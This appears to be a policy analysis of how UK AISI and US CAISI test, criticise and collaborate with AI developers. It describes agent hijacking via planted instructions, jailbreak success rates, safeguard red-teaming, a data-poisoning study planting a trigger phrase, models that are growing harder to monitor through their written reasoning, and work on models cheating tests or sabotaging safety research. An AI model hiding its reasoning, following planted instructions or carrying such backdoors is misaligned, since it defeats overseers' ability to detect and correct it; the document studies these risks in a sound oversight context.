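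The government gave the institute no responsibility for release decisions, which explains why it has not advised against a release. That does not explain why it has not rebuked a company, because an evaluator without power over releases can still point out that a company's claim conflicts with the evaluator's results. The Astra report came close to doing so but did not. The reason may be ordinary scientific caution, since the two tests measured different things, or a wish to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The published text fits both explanations equally well.

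### The case for private criticism

A defender of the institutes could reply that they criticize developers frankly in private, and that this gets flaws fixed sooner. CAISI found a way to bypass the security protections of OpenAI's systems about half the time, and OpenAI says it fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. Publishing the flaw before it was fixed would have helped attackers. A company that trusts an institute to be discreet may also share unfinished models and internal details that it would otherwise withhold.

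Public criticism is also less effective than its supporters might hope. The Belfer Center's study found that companies seldom document a specific response to it. The study had no comparable set of private findings, so it does not show that private criticism works better, but it does weaken the assumption that a company will act once a problem is public.

The defense works best for flaws that a developer can fix quickly, such as a gap in a filter. Astra's tendency to leave its permitted scope may need further training to correct, and in the meantime users need to know about it so that they can write clearer instructions and restrict what the model can reach. Private criticism is also a poor response to misleading public claims, because a confidential letter to the company doesn't reach the people it misled.

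Even when a developer can fix a flaw quickly, the argument supports only a delay in publication. Security researchers often tell a software company about a flaw first and publish it once the company has fixed it or a deadline has passed. In a September 2025 post, UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this practice could work for AI safeguards.

An outsider could test the defense with a record of when the institute reported each flaw, when the developer repaired it and when the institute published it. The record could leave out the method of attack, but it would have to include flaws that the developer never repaired. Suppose an institute reports ten flaws privately, and developers repair six of them in 5 days each and ignore the other four. It publishes ten similar flaws, and developers repair all of them in 20 days each. If the record covered only repaired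 flaws, private criticism would look four times as fast, even though four of the privately reported flaws were still open after a month and all the published ones had been repaired.

The comparison would also need to account for severity. Institutes are more likely to keep dangerous flaws private, and developers are more likely to repair them quickly, so private reports could seem to lead to faster repairs even if secrecy made no difference. One solution is to compare flaws of similar severity. Alternatively, the institute could report every flaw privately but vary the deadline for publication, for example by choosing at random between 30 and 90 days for less dangerous flaws. If developers took just as long to make repairs under either deadline, the prospect of publicity would seem to add little. If they tended to finish shortly before each deadline, publicity would be a major reason for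 the timing of their repairs.

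## How institutes treat developers with which they have no agreement

Outsiders have no such record, but they can compare how an institute treats its partners with how it treats companies that give it no special access. Chinese developers are the best available comparison group because they usually publish their models' weights, and an institute has no early access to lose by criticizing them. CAISI has been more outspoken about their models than about its partners' models. UK AISI mostly has not, even though it depends more on its partners' goodwill. This suggests that something other than fear of losing access explains CAISI's behavior.

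### CAISI on DeepSeek and Kimi K2 Thinking

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It compared them on 19 benchmarks with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and hacking, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

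The security results were more lopsided. In agent hijacking, an attacker tries to divert an agent from the user's task by planting instructions in material it will read, such as an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents built on the American models. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

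CAISI's announcement had "Shortcomings and Risks" in its title. In it, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the report was clear that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* reported that he repeated this on social media, and noted that CAISI had not tested DeepSeek's new V3.2. CAISI also went further than its evidence in one heading, which stated that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones. CAISI had based this on a single American model, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

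CAISI was calmer in December 2025 about Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. It called the model the most capable yet from China, but behind the leading American ones. K2 Thinking did trail them in hacking and programming, scoring 40% on Cybench, a hacking benchmark, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5. But it had the highest score of all seven models on one of the two mathematics benchmarks, narrowly ahead of GPT-5, and beat Opus 4 on both. CAISI listed the mathematics scores in its table but did not mention them in its key findings. It did mention censorship there, reporting that the model agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English.

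DeepSeek's published results put its V4 Pro model about level with American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's May 2026 evaluation put it level with the much older GPT-5. CAISI had committed to its set of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to rule out errors in its setup. It also published a finding unfavorable to American companies, that V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American equivalent, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks.

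By July, CAISI had made such comparisons part of its format. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) quotes the Chinese developer's claims next to the test results and adds a "CAISI Comment" where the two differ. Neither institute has published a report on a partner's model in this format. UK AISI's report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, did not include OpenAI's conflicting claim.

The GLM-5.2 report also included some favorable findings. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on the model, and it refused most openly malicious requests about hacking. However, it never refused when CAISI used it as an agent to develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

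### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot released its next major model, Kimi K3, on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on 23 July. They tested only hacking ability, and ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model.

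One test was ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark based on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. A model earns credit for each stage of an exploit, from reaching the flawed code to the most severe outcome, running any code it chooses on the target. The other test was The Last Ones, the simulated network attack that UK AISI had also used to test Claude Mythos Preview. The American average on ExploitBench in the table below comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

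| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws exploited to run any code, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average steps reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable models in earlier tests had succeeded six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but noted that the simulation had no active defenders. UK AISI had reached almost the same conclusion about Mythos Preview in April, with the same caveat, so on this point it treated a Chinese company the same way as a partner.

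The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. They tested the American models with system-level safeguards, such as filters, switched off. This made the capability comparison fair, since K3's safeguards had not held it back, but it provides no evidence about whether the American safeguards would have stopped an attacker. CAISI had handled this better in its GLM-5.2 report, where it measured capability with those safeguards off and then separately tested the safeguards on the public versions of the American models.

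The joint assessment names K3 and GLM-5.2 but calls the models that beat them only "the most cyber-capable U.S. models". Six days earlier, CAISI had published the GLM-5.2 report, which named Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gave their scores. Testing with system-level safeguards off does not explain the omission, because CAISI had tested those three models the same way for the earlier report. Protecting an unreleased product does not explain it either, because the joint assessment refers to publicly available versions of the American models.

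Readers cannot easily work out which American models the joint assessment averaged. The best ExploitBench score in the GLM-5.2 report was Mythos Preview's 57%, well below the 76% average in the joint assessment. The institutes may have used stronger models, or they may have changed the test, since GLM-5.2's score also rose, from 21% to 24%. They may have averaged the American results only to avoid ranking partners against each other, but a company might also prefer not to be named beside a high score for breaking into computers.

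### Partners as the yardstick

CAISI uses its partners' models only for comparison, which makes the partners look good even when their results are worrying. In its DeepSeek evaluation, the American models complied with about 8% of overtly malicious requests after a common jailbreak. A report on those models alone could have led with that finding, but it looks like a success next to DeepSeek's 94%. UK AISI later found that experts could jailbreak every system they tested. This does not contradict CAISI's numbers, but someone who read only CAISI's reports would have a rosier view of American safeguards.

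The comparisons are also commercially useful. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported that many companies prefer Chinese models because they are cheaper, and that lobbyists were urging Washington to treat open models as a security threat. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, cited CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. It added that simple attacks bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic, a partner developer, thus used a government evaluation to support an unfavorable comparison with a competitor. This does not make the evaluation wrong, and nothing suggests that Anthropic asked for it.

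UK AISI's tone is different. Its main report on Chinese models, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares open models with closed ones and hardly treats nationality as an issue. It begins its discussion of open weights with their benefits, such as privacy and low cost. It found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, and acknowledged that its setup probably underestimated the two Chinese models slightly. It also names the Anthropic and OpenAI models used for comparison. The institute was blunter about GPT-6 Astra, a partner's model, than about either Chinese model.

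### Explanations other than favoritism

CAISI has been harder on Chinese developers than on its partners, but the White House's AI Action Plan directs it to research Chinese frontier models and, "as appropriate, publish evaluations" of their censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the party, quoted this instruction in a letter to Lutnick. CAISI describes its task as assessing both American and foreign systems, but the instruction to publish concerns Chinese ones.

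This explains CAISI's choice of models well, but it explains what CAISI reports about them less well. By summer 2026 CAISI had stopped publishing results on censorship, the one subject the quoted passage specifies, but was still publishing results on hacking. The instruction also does not prevent CAISI from publishing evaluations of American models.

Open weights are another good reason to name a model. As AISI explains, a developer that has published its weights can no longer withdraw the model, monitor its users or ban them. A public warning is therefore more useful than a private letter to the developer. However, OpenAI's gpt-oss also has open weights, and CAISI used it only for comparison. By CAISI's figures, K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads as gpt-oss a month after release. If CAISI had chosen models mainly to warn people about open weights, gpt-oss would have been the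 more urgent subject.

CAISI may also be harsher about Chinese safeguards because they are weaker. The gap between 94% and 8% is too large to be a matter of wording, and UK AISI, which has no instruction to promote American AI, wrote that safeguards had barely impeded its tests of recent open models. Both institutes also found GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6. CAISI's criticisms are therefore probably accurate, but that doesn't show that it would publish an equally bad result about a partner. UK AISI's pooled report, for example, did not name the company whose biological safeguards failed in 30 minutes.

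National rivalry probably explains much of the publicity. In a letter, Senator Ted Budd praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, so that businesses can "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Politicians can also use results that favor China. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), the White House adviser David Sacks called K3's success "concerning" and used it to argue for a hands-off approach to AI at home. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 had beaten Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ranking of front-end coding. The institutes' hacking assessment a week later could not show whether America still led overall.

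The change in CAISI's tone also seems to reflect politics rather than access. Its September 2025 announcement was built around American dominance, while its July 2026 report called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed". CAISI had no privileged access to Chinese models either time and its dependence on Chinese developers did not change, so the shift must have another cause, perhaps a change in the models, the staff or what ministers wanted from the announcement.

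### What comparison could separate these explanations

The explanations make different predictions about developers that are neither Chinese nor partners.

| Explanation | Models that an institute would criticize most freely |
|---|---|
| Fear of losing access | Those of any developer without an agreement, including American and European ones |
| White House instruction | Chinese models, and only at CAISI |
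| Open weights | Open models from any country, including gpt-oss |
| Weak safeguards | Any model with equally weak safeguards |
| National rivalry | Chinese models, whether open or closed |

CAISI did not announce agreements with the American developers Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI until May 2026. Before then it published evaluations of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, but NIST's list of CAISI's publications has none devoted to a model from any of the three American companies. If the lack of an agreement were enough to make CAISI outspoken, it would probably have published at least one. This fits the White House instruction and national rivalry better than fear of losing access. But CAISI may have been hoping for agreements with all three, and an institute that wants an agreement with a developer has much the same reason to be tactful as one that already depends on it.

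European developers would be a clearer test of how CAISI treats developers with which it has no agreement, because they are foreign but not adversaries. The French company Mistral, for example, publishes the weights of many of its models. No title or summary in NIST's list or UK AISI's index of posts names a Mistral model. This absence is hard to interpret, because UK AISI chose the open models in its July report on the basis that they might lead the field in hacking, and a weaker model may not have been worth testing.

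In a better comparison, an institute would choose a Chinese model, a European model and a partner's model with similar abilities and similarly weak safeguards, run the same tests on each, and commit in advance to publishing the results in the same format. The most likely explanation would be fear of losing access if it then named the Chinese and European developers but not the partner, and nationality if it named only the Chinese developer.

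CAISI could start with results it already has. For the GLM-5.2 report, it tested the safeguards of the public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It could publish a separate report on each, with the developer's claims next to its own findings, as it did for Z.ai.

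## Joint research and safeguard red-teaming

The institutes do much of their work on partners' safeguards alongside the companies' engineers. Testers attack a safeguard, the company repairs it, and the testers attack it again. UK AISI also writes research papers with developers' staff. This work gives an institute access that other outsiders rarely get, but it also gives it a stake in the safeguards it tests.

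### How joint red-teaming works

Government testers can see much more of a safeguard than a customer trying to get around it, who sees only whether the model answers. In May 2025 UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's protections against biological misuse, including those on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It let them read the reasoning of the AI models that monitor conversations, which helped them find weaknesses faster. It also switched off selected defenses so that they could examine the others separately, and stopped its systems from banning their accounts.

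Anthropic gave both institutes similar help in testing the classifiers that screen its models' inputs and outputs. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company supplied models with protections ranging from none to full. Testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to stronger defenses. They also received a description of how the safeguards fit together, a record of known weaknesses, and the classifiers' score for each attempt.

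When the testers find a flaw, they report it to the company, whose engineers assess it and decide what to change. Depending on the report, OpenAI responded to UK AISI by changing its software, changing how it enforced its policies, or training its classifiers further. It also built special test versions based on UK AISI's findings, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week from May until the release of GPT-5 in August. Anthropic and its testers were in touch daily during critical periods.

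OpenAI pointed out that real attackers would lack the advantages this access gave the testers and would find some of the flaws much harder to discover. A flaw found with inside help may therefore be less dangerous than it sounds. For the same reason, a failed attempt to break a safeguard is more reassuring when the testers had inside help than when they were outsiders.

### What the companies reported in September 2025

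OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of this work on 12 September 2025.

| Testers and company | What they tested | Flaws | Repairs | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI with OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | Two, which CAISI combined into one attack | Both flaws fixed | One business day |
| UK AISI with OpenAI | Biological safeguards, including those on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | More than a dozen reports | Changes to software, enforcement and classifiers | Not given |
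| CAISI and UK AISI with Anthropic | Several versions of the classifiers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Five kinds; no count | Patches and one redesign | Not given |

The flaws CAISI found were the most serious that either company described in detail. They could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer that ChatGPT Agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought OpenAI's other defenses made the flaws useless to attackers, but changed its mind after combining the flaws with an agent-hijacking attack. The work drew on both conventional computer security and machine learning, which a government laboratory is well placed to combine.

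However, CAISI attacked the version that OpenAI had already released, so customers had been using a product with these flaws. OpenAI did not say for how long, or whether anyone else had found them. Anthropic also reported that the institutes found flaws before and after it released its models. Ministers tend to describe the work more simply, as when the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke in Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* of finding vulnerabilities and fixing them "before they are widely used".

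The flaws in Anthropic's classifiers included vulnerability to misleading instructions, three ways of disguising harmful material, and attacks refined by an automated system. Anthropic responded to one of the disguises by redesigning its safeguards instead of blocking only that attack. This is the best example in either account of what a long collaboration can achieve, because a redesign can remove a whole class of flaws. Anthropic had not yet resolved the flaw exposed by the automated attacks, as it wrote only that it was using the result to improve its safeguards.

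Neither company said how many flaws remained. OpenAI listed the kinds of repair that followed from "some" of the dozen or more reports, but did not say what happened to the rest. UK AISI's director wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) that biological red-teaming with the two companies had revealed "dozens of vulnerabilities", but he did not say how many the companies had fixed.

OpenAI also reported "UK AISI's view" that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. It wrote that by the end, testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past the whole system, and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have been banned. That prediction is plausible but untested, because OpenAI had turned off bans for the testers.

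UK AISI did not express that view in its announcement. *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a few paragraphs long, credits both companies with providing the access AISI needed, and directs readers to their websites for details. NIST (2025) did the same later that month. Most public accounts of successful repairs therefore come from companies that benefit from looking secure. The institutes presumably found no serious errors in the accounts they recommended, but readers cannot learn about flaws the companies left out.

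### Evaluating one's own advice

UK AISI says its safeguard work is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help leading developers strengthen their systems. The American institute likewise planned from the start to advise Anthropic and OpenAI on safety improvements. These two aims can conflict when an institute judges a safeguard it helped repair, since a poor result would reflect badly on its own work. Beaumont listed helping to fix critical vulnerabilities among UK AISI's ten main achievements of 2025, so the institute's reputation depends partly on those repairs working.

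The problem would remain even if the testers were impartial. Suppose a safeguard has 20 flaws, and an institute's methods can find 12 of them. The company repairs those 12, and the institute tests again and finds nothing. It can truthfully report that every flaw it found is gone, although 8 remain. A second group with different methods might quickly find several of these.

Something like this could happen with OpenAI's monitoring system. The company improved the system using a set of universal jailbreaks that UK AISI had discovered, and measured it against the same set. That is a sensible way to check that old attacks no longer work, but good results on that set are weak evidence that the system would stop new ones.

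Financial auditors have a similar conflict of interest, and US law bars them from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit. Unlike auditors who sell consulting, the institutes are not paid by companies for advice. They also have a better reason to combine testing and advising, because the people who find a flaw often understand best how to fix it.

There is only weak evidence that UK AISI is lenient toward safeguards it helped improve. In December 2025, after months of work on OpenAI's and Anthropic's biological safeguards, it reported publicly that safeguards were improving. The report pooled results and named no models, so readers could not tell whether AISI had helped repair the safeguards that improved most. But AISI also disclosed that testers had broken every system, which it might have played down if it wanted to praise its own work.

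UK AISI also kept looking for new flaws. Its 2026 blog index lists an automated technique, published in February, for producing universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In spring the institute broke the safeguards on GPT-5.5, although it had worked with OpenAI on safeguards the year before. In July it described attacks on the monitors that frontier companies use internally. Helping developers has evidently not stopped the institute from attacking their defenses, though it could still affect how the institute words its conclusions.

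Having the other institute retest a safeguard would help only if that institute had not helped repair it. Both had worked on Anthropic's classifiers, so neither could test them independently. The companies also use other testers. Anthropic pays members of the public for reporting flaws, and OpenAI's biological safeguards went through more than 5,000 hours of testing in three other campaigns. These testers check the institutes' methods, but the companies have considerable control over what the public learns from them.

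UK AISI may soon be judging more of its own advice. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) announced in October that the institute would work with developers on practices that could later inform formal standards, but did not seek to make any of them mandatory. If a company followed those practices and its model still behaved dangerously, the institute would have to decide whether to blame the company or AISI's own guidance.

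### The data-poisoning study

UK AISI's research papers with developers raise this conflict less directly, because they usually concern AI systems in general rather than one company's product. The most substantial is a study of data poisoning that UK AISI published in October 2025 with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents in a model's training text. Developers train models on large amounts of public web text, so almost anyone can attempt this.

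Earlier researchers had assumed that to poison a model, an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of its training data. That would make larger models safer, since even 0.1% of their training data would be more text than an attacker could realistically plant. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the number of documents mattered instead.

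The researchers trained models of four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Each model normally received about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest learned from over 20 times as much text as the smallest. The researchers added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained a certain phrase. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each of the 24 combinations, or 72 in all.

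A hundred documents did not work, but 250 were enough for every model size. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the phrase meant noticeably worse text, and the rises at the end of training exceeded 200.

In smaller experiments, the researchers found the same pattern when the poisoned documents made a model switch from English to German, and when they poisoned a later stage of training. However, they did not test whether the effect would survive the safety training that commercial models receive. As Anthropic acknowledged in its summary, it is also unclear whether 250 documents would be enough for larger models or more harmful behavior.

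The paper's contribution notes suggest that the public institutions shaped the research question. Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of UK AISI ran the experiments that led to the central hypothesis. Javier Rando of Anthropic and ETH Zurich, advised by two Anthropic colleagues, designed and ran the main experiments. Alexandra Souly of UK AISI ran most of the other experiments. Six of the 13 authors worked at the Turing Institute, four at UK AISI and three at Anthropic.

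Some of the computing power came from British public supercomputers. The paper does not state whose machines trained the 72 models, though Anthropic may well have provided them, since its researcher ran that part. The later experiments used models that anyone could download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the service open to any customer. The paper lists none of Anthropic's own Claude models.

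The result was somewhat unwelcome to Anthropic, which sells large models, because it implies that attacks become easier as models grow. The company published it anyway, arguing that defenders would benefit more than attackers. But the whole industry shares this weakness, and outsiders would be the ones exploiting it, so the study is little evidence that Anthropic would help an institute publish a flaw found only in its own products.

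Anthropic also did not need to rely on the institute's reputation in this case. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic finds 250 poisoned documents are enough to backdoor large language models*, credited the discovery to Anthropic alone, although the article's first sentence named the company's partners.

### Monitoring models' written reasoning

A joint paper can also become unwelcome after publication. Many recent models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act, and other software can scan this text for signs of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) argued that this opportunity for monitoring was valuable and that developers could easily lose it.

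Current models can do only limited reasoning without writing it down, so they probably have to work out a long, difficult plan in writing. The paper warned that training a model to produce acceptable-looking reasoning could teach it to hide its intentions. New designs might also let models reason at length without writing anything down.

Tomek Korbak of UK AISI and Mikita Balesni of the nonprofit Apollo Research were the lead authors. Of the 41 authors, six worked at UK AISI and 22 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, including all three senior authors. The paper reports no new experiments, so nobody had to supply models or computing power, and it does not record who proposed the topic. According to a note, the authors speak for themselves and not necessarily for their employers.

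The authors asked developers to design tests of monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can catch a model's misbehavior, to publish the results, and to consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. They did not propose a minimum standard, and accepted that a developer might reasonably give up some monitorability to make a model better behaved. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly described several of its recommendations on the subject as "one consideration among many".

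Staff from competing companies might not have signed anything stricter, but there were also technical reasons for caution. For example, the paper avoids recommending that developers show users a model's written reasoning, because this could create pressure to train models to make their reasoning look safe.

The paper became awkward for OpenAI in September 2026, when the company reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, pointed out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had co-written the paper, which asked developers to report exactly this. Constantin added that the European Union's code of practice turns the request into a filing to its AI Office. Advice that companies helped write can therefore gain force through regulation.

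OpenAI followed the advice on disclosure. Its system card for Astra has a long section on monitorability, including an evaluation by UK AISI. It is hard to say that OpenAI ignored the advice on release, because the paper had asked developers only to consider monitorability. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) noted that OpenAI released the model despite the scrutiny, and concluded that concern for reputation may not be enough.

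Davies and Bearman also checked what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind disclose about monitorability. No company reported all five of the measures that Davies and Bearman considered most useful, although at least one company reported each measure. Outsiders have trouble checking the published figures because most come from the companies' private tests. Companies have reasons to restrict access to their models' raw reasoning, including that rivals could train their own models on it. An institute the companies trust can therefore do research on monitorability that most academics cannot.

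UK AISI used that access to publish unfavourable findings. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported on 2 December that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The evidence came from the institute's own pre-deployment tests. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), described results for named models from OpenAI and Anthropic, and for one model whose developer the institute did not disclose.

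This is good evidence that the institute can work with developers on a problem and then publicly report that their models are making it worse. It was an easier test than criticizing a safeguard the institute had helped build, because developers are responsible for the decline. UK AISI had also warned of such a decline in May, so the findings supported its own forecast.

By then the companies' researchers were reporting similar results. Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent. Korbak, who had since worked at OpenAI, was a co-author. UK AISI was therefore not alone in reporting bad news, which made such findings less risky to publish.

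### Who chooses the topics

Companies can influence a research agenda without suppressing anything, by cooperating on some subjects and not others. UK AISI's December 2025 partnership with Google DeepMind covers written reasoning, the social and emotional effects of AI, and its economic effects. Isaac and Larter said the partners focused on areas where the company's expertise could help. For the economic research, the partners plan to simulate real-world tasks and have experts score the results, to help predict effects on jobs. The company shares its models and data, but neither side specified who would supply the computing power.

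These subjects are important, and it makes sense for a company to contribute where it knows most. But a company is unlikely to offer its models and staff for a study of whether it keeps its promises to testers, which was the question in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

UK AISI's announcement left out the social and emotional research, but Beaumont's review of the year included it eleven days later, so the omission probably did not reflect a disagreement about what to study.

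It is hard to tell what the partnership has produced. In UK AISI's index of posts, whose latest dated entry is from 26 October, no title or summary from 2026 lists a frontier developer as a co-author. But the index is a poor guide to joint papers, since its summaries seldom list authors and it has no separate post on the 2025 paper on written reasoning. It does record new partnerships with Microsoft, on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI, and with ElevenLabs, on the security and social effects of AI voices.

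The same index provides some evidence that companies have not taken over the agenda. In 2026 UK AISI also published work on subjects developers might not have chosen: whether models cheat in tests, whether they would sabotage safety research and whether they admit to being AI when users ask. However, a list of published work cannot show which projects the institute dropped, or never considered, because it lacked the access it needed.

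### Borrowing an institute's name

Companies also cite joint work to persuade the public or policymakers that they are careful. Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments lists both institutes among the "independent organizations" that test its models. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says their work led to "concrete improvements" in the company's systems. The institutes' own statements support both descriptions up to a point. The institutes are government bodies outside the companies, and they did help find flaws.

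The word "independent" could still mislead readers, because it usually suggests that a tester had no part in designing what it tests. That is not quite true of an institute that spent months helping a company improve its safeguards. "Concrete improvements" could also mislead, since the phrase could describe a system with no known serious flaws or one with several that remain unfixed.

The institutes could correct this by publishing their own record of flaws and repairs, including whether the final retest covered new attacks as well as old ones.

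## Staff moves, pay and budgets

Several people who have led the institutes' research used to work for the companies. Governments had few specialists of their own. Ian Hogarth, UK AISI's first chair, recalled in its *Fourth progress report* (2024) that the whole science and technology department employed one AI researcher when he arrived in June 2023. Within a year the institute had more than 30 technical researchers, and its technical staff later passed 100.

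### Who moved where

Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before joining UK AISI in October 2023, and by May 2024 she was its chief technology officer. In August 2025 she also became the prime minister's AI adviser, splitting her time between Downing Street and the institute, according to Data Centre Review's *Former OpenAI executive Jade Leung named as Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). She advises on both AI's risks and how Britain can benefit from it, so one of the institute's leaders also helps the government pursue the growth it hopes developers will bring.

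Geoffrey Irving ran safety teams at OpenAI and then at DeepMind. He left DeepMind in December 2023 and started at UK AISI four months later. His *Reflections on AISI* attributes the gap to family travel and a mathematics project, and mentions no waiting period. He became chief scientist, then left in 2026 to co-found Resolution, a research organization, and planned to keep an advisory role at the institute.

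In the US, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* identifies CAISI's head of AI safety as Paul Christiano, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, stepped down shortly after President Trump's inauguration in January 2025 and later joined Anthropic as head of "beneficial deployments", according to Goldman (2026) in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the 2025 paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, went from UK AISI to OpenAI.

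| Person | Post | Earlier work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | UK AISI from October 2023; chief technology officer by May 2024 | OpenAI | Also the prime minister's adviser from August 2025 |
| Geoffrey Irving | UK AISI from April 2024; research director, then chief scientist | OpenAI, Google DeepMind | Resolution |
| Adam Beaumont | UK AISI interim director, September 2025 to August 2026 | GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency | GCHQ |
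| Henry de Zoete | UK AISI director, named August 2026 | Government adviser, startup founder | In post |
| Elizabeth Kelly | First director of the US institute, until early 2025 | Biden administration | **Anthropic** |
| Paul Christiano | CAISI head of AI safety | OpenAI | In post in summer 2026 |
| Collin Burns | Chosen to direct CAISI, April 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Removed within days |
| Chris Fall | CAISI director, April to July 2026 | Energy Department; MITRE, a research nonprofit | Resigned |

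Apart from Burns, none of the directors in the table came from a developer. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* expected Beaumont's appointment to strengthen the institute's ties with the intelligence agencies, and UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) noted that de Zoete had helped set up the institute. The staff who came from developers mostly led research, so they were well placed to influence what the institutes study and how, but probably had less say over relations with ministers.

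People also move between AI developers and the offices that give the institutes their instructions. Dean Ball helped draft the AI Action Plan, which directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. He has since joined OpenAI to build a policy team, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*.

### What former employees bring with them

People who have worked for a developer know what results it is likely to have on file, so they know what to ask for. They can also help testers interpret a low score. In Irving's first few days, officials asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul commitments, the safety pledges that developers made in May 2024.

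People who give up a developer's salary to work for the government may also be unusually critical of the industry. Irving wrote in *Why I joined AISI* that market forces constantly push AI companies to prefer speed to caution. He thought safety work inside a company could also speed up AI development, and he had found this risk uncomfortable even though he believed the benefits often outweighed it.

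But he also left DeepMind assuming that most of the safety research he would want to do belonged inside the companies, which had better access to models and more computing power. He later called this "a bad take" and, uncharitably, blamed it on his "AI lab blinders". He thinks company safety teams choose from a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of groupthink.

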